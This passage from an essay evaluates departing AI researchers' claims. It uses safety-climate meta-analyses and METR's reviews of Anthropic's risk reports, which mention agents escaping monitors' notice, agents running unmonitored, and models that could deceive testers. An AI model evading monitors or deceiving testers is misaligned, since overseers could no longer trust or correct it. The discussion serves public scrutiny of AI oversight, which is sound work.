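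Beus, Payne and colleagues (2010), in *Safety Climate and Injuries*, asked whether a poor safety climate predicts injuries or injuries worsen people's view of the climate. Many previous studies had compared survey answers with injuries from before the survey but treated the results as if the climate had come first. Beus and colleagues included only studies that made the order clear and analyzed each direction separately.

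| Meta-analysis | What it compared | Results combined | People or groups | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Christian and colleagues | Individual perceptions with accidents and injuries | 27 | 27,639 | −0.14 |
| Christian and colleagues | Group climate with accidents and injuries | 13 | 421 | −0.39 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries with later individual perceptions | 32 | 16,011 | −0.16 |
| Beus and colleagues | Injuries with later group climate | 10 | 251 | −0.29 |
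| Beus and colleagues | Group climate with later injuries | 11 | 448 | −0.24 |

A correlation of 0 means there is no straight-line relationship, and −1 means a perfect one, in which injuries fall steadily as the climate improves. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with variation in the other. In the first analysis, that share is about 15% for group climate and 2% for individual perceptions, so a group's shared view is much more informative about injuries than one member's.

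Resentment probably doesn't explain the whole relationship between a bad climate and accidents. Resentful workers might exaggerate both, which would create a relationship where none existed. But Christian and colleagues found a stronger correlation for group climate when the injuries came from medical or regulatory records (−0.42) than when workers reported their own (−0.21). The weaker figure is based on only two results.

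Group climate predicted later injuries, and injuries predicted later group climate slightly better, a difference that Beus and colleagues call very small. They also found that results varied a great deal between workplaces. They expected 95% of true correlations between climate and later injuries to fall between −0.65 and 0.18, so in some workplaces a better climate may predict no fewer injuries. Climate also predicted injuries less well when researchers counted them over longer periods, which suggests that an old judgement of a lab's culture needs updating.

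Workers' view of their managers' commitment to safety predicted later injuries more consistently than the other parts of safety climate did, with a correlation of −0.30 and a range that excluded zero. When a departing researcher's account mixes many complaints about culture, it is therefore sensible to start with what the leaders did about safety problems.

### Why one leaver is not a survey

These studies support asking a lab's staff about its culture, but they don't validate the verdict of one person who left. A survey reaches both content and angry staff, and averaging their answers reduces the effect of any one person's temperament or bad manager. Departing researchers' accounts come only from people who chose both to leave and to write about it. Christian and colleagues would not have counted one such researcher's opinion as group climate unless coworkers shared it.

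A rough conversion to likelihood ratios shows how much difference this makes. If we split workplaces into halves by climate, and again by number of injuries, a correlation of 0.39 means that about 69.5% of those with worse climates are in the high-injury half, compared with 30.5% of those with better climates. That is a likelihood ratio of about 2.3. For individual perceptions, a correlation of 0.14 gives 57% and 43%, a ratio of about 1.3, which would raise a 20% estimate only to 25%.

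The ratio of 2 in the worked example is therefore closer to what a whole group's shared view would justify. The conversion is only a guide, because injuries differ from skipped reviews and someone who ran a safety team for three years may know much more than an average worker. But a reader who uses a ratio well above 2 for one person's judgement of a culture should be able to say what that person saw.

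One employee's feeling that everything is rushed is almost no evidence of a safety problem by itself. Among the parts of safety climate that Christian and colleagues measured in individuals, work pressure had the weakest correlation with accidents and injuries, at 0.07 in a combined sample of more than 21,000 people.

Beus and colleagues found only one study, of 49 workers, that tested whether one person's perception predicts later injuries, so they could not do a meta-analysis. Their figure of −0.16 for individuals describes how people's opinions change after injuries. Robinson published his essay after the break-in at Hugging Face, so his low opinion of OpenAI's culture may likewise be partly a result of the incident. If so, that opinion isn't independent evidence of what caused the incident.

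Beus and colleagues warn against confusing a dangerous job with a poor safety climate. Offshore drilling is risky even at a company that takes every precaution. Questionnaires that asked about both tended to show stronger relationships with past injuries, partly because dangerous jobs injure more people. Departing AI researchers often mix the two. A researcher who is terrified of superintelligence may describe a careful lab in the same words as a careless one, because the fear comes from the technology.

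Finally, the studies counted injuries to workers, which happen often enough to compare one workplace with another. The failures people fear most from AI would be rare and would mainly hurt outsiders. A lab could have an excellent record on everyday security mistakes and still be unprepared for a model that deceives its testers. Even so, a standard survey of everyone at several labs, run and published every year by an outside group, would be far better evidence about their cultures than a handful of resignation letters.

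### Who can check for the public

Who should check a claim depends on what the claim is about. Reporters confirmed what was in OpenAI's exit agreements by obtaining them. Courts can question witnesses under oath, and an attorney general can demand internal messages. Technical evaluators have to check claims about how well a lab tests and monitors its models, and they need to see more than the lab publishes.

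Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, show how much that access can matter. The three work for METR and had read Anthropic's internal version of the report. Their review, published on October 20, assessed Anthropic's argument that catastrophic harm from misaligned models (models that act against their developers' intentions) was unlikely. Their best guess was that the risk was low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment".

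The reviewers thought Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested, because they had seen examples that the company withheld from the public version. Even a careful reader of the public version alone would have trusted the monitoring too much. Anthropic may have had a good reason to withhold the examples, since describing how agents escape notice could help others do the same. That would answer a charge of deception, but the public would still have thought too well of the monitoring.

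Jurkovic and colleagues describe the review as "relatively lightweight". They relied only on the internal report and did not inspect the monitoring system themselves. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or redacted any part of it but did neither, and the reviewers say they changed none of their conclusions before publication.

Withheld material doesn't always affect a report's conclusions. For METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in a pilot assessment of the AI agents they used internally. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Such a statement is useful even to readers who can't see the redacted passages, and assessing four companies together makes it easier to treat them alike.

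Companies can also disclose embarrassing things without being asked. The public version of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) has a section on the limitations of its monitoring. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026) discusses a disclosure about agents that had access to sensitive resources and ran without monitoring or restrictions. He gives Anthropic credit for such disclosures as long as it isn't silently leaving out the worst ones. Only someone with access to the unpublished material can check whether Anthropic is leaving them out.

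Anthropic gave METR more access that autumn. On October 15 it announced that six METR staff were getting nearly the same use of its internal systems as its own risk assessment team, and it kept no veto over publication of their risk analysis, according to *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026). But Anthropic could still redact confidential evidence. It redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative for *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (METR, 2026), which examined how much AI was speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic said it wanted to remove information that could help other developers move faster. METR could publish its main conclusions and list what it had been unable to discuss, so readers could see how much they were taking on trust.

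Anthropic's public and private wording on the same subject differed, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). In its public August report, Anthropic wrote that AI had sped up its research a good deal, though by less than a factor of two. In the private version, it gave a central estimate just below two and added that the true figure could plausibly be higher. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. The public statement may have been accurate, but a reader could easily have imagined a figure of 1.3. As in *Omnicare*, whether the statement misled anyone depends on what readers would have taken from it.

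Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not, because METR has too few staff and Anthropic can withdraw METR's access at any time. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works from a research center that also hosts some of them. An accountant with similar ties to a client would probably have to give up the audit.

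Friendship and the fear of losing access would both push METR towards reassuring conclusions, so its criticisms deserve more weight than its reassurances. It has made several criticisms. In its review of Anthropic's February Risk Report, METR found that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low (*Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report*, 2026). In its review of the August report, METR agreed that the risk of catastrophe was low but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold (*Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, 2026).

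Cotra proposes that evaluators publish as much of their evidence as they can, so that outside scientists can reach their own conclusions and tell a rigorous evaluator from a friendly one. Redactions will limit this, and outsiders will still have to trust that evaluators aren't lying. But they would no longer have to take every difficult judgement on trust.

Even an evaluator with full access to a lab's systems would be unable to resolve many departing researchers' accounts. METR's reviews of Anthropic cover how dangerous the models are and how well the company argues that they are safe. They don't establish what an executive told a colleague or why a company fired someone, which would take witnesses and personnel records.

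### How to read a new account

1. Find the person's own words. A headline may call someone a whistleblower who has alleged no wrongdoing.
2. Break the account into single claims. Mark whether each concerns the lab's conduct or the danger of its course, and whether the writer saw the events or heard about them.
3. For each specific claim, name the record or witness that could settle it, and find out whether anyone has checked.
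4. Write down an estimate before reading the lab's reply. Lower it if the reply addresses the claim with evidence, and leave it alone if the reply is a general assurance.
5. Look for independent support. Ten articles about one letter are one source.
6. Ask what the writer was free to disclose, and how many others left without complaint.
7. Move a little for a culture judgement, further for an unchecked specific from someone in a position to know, and furthest for a confirmed one. Note what would change the estimate, and look again when new records appear.
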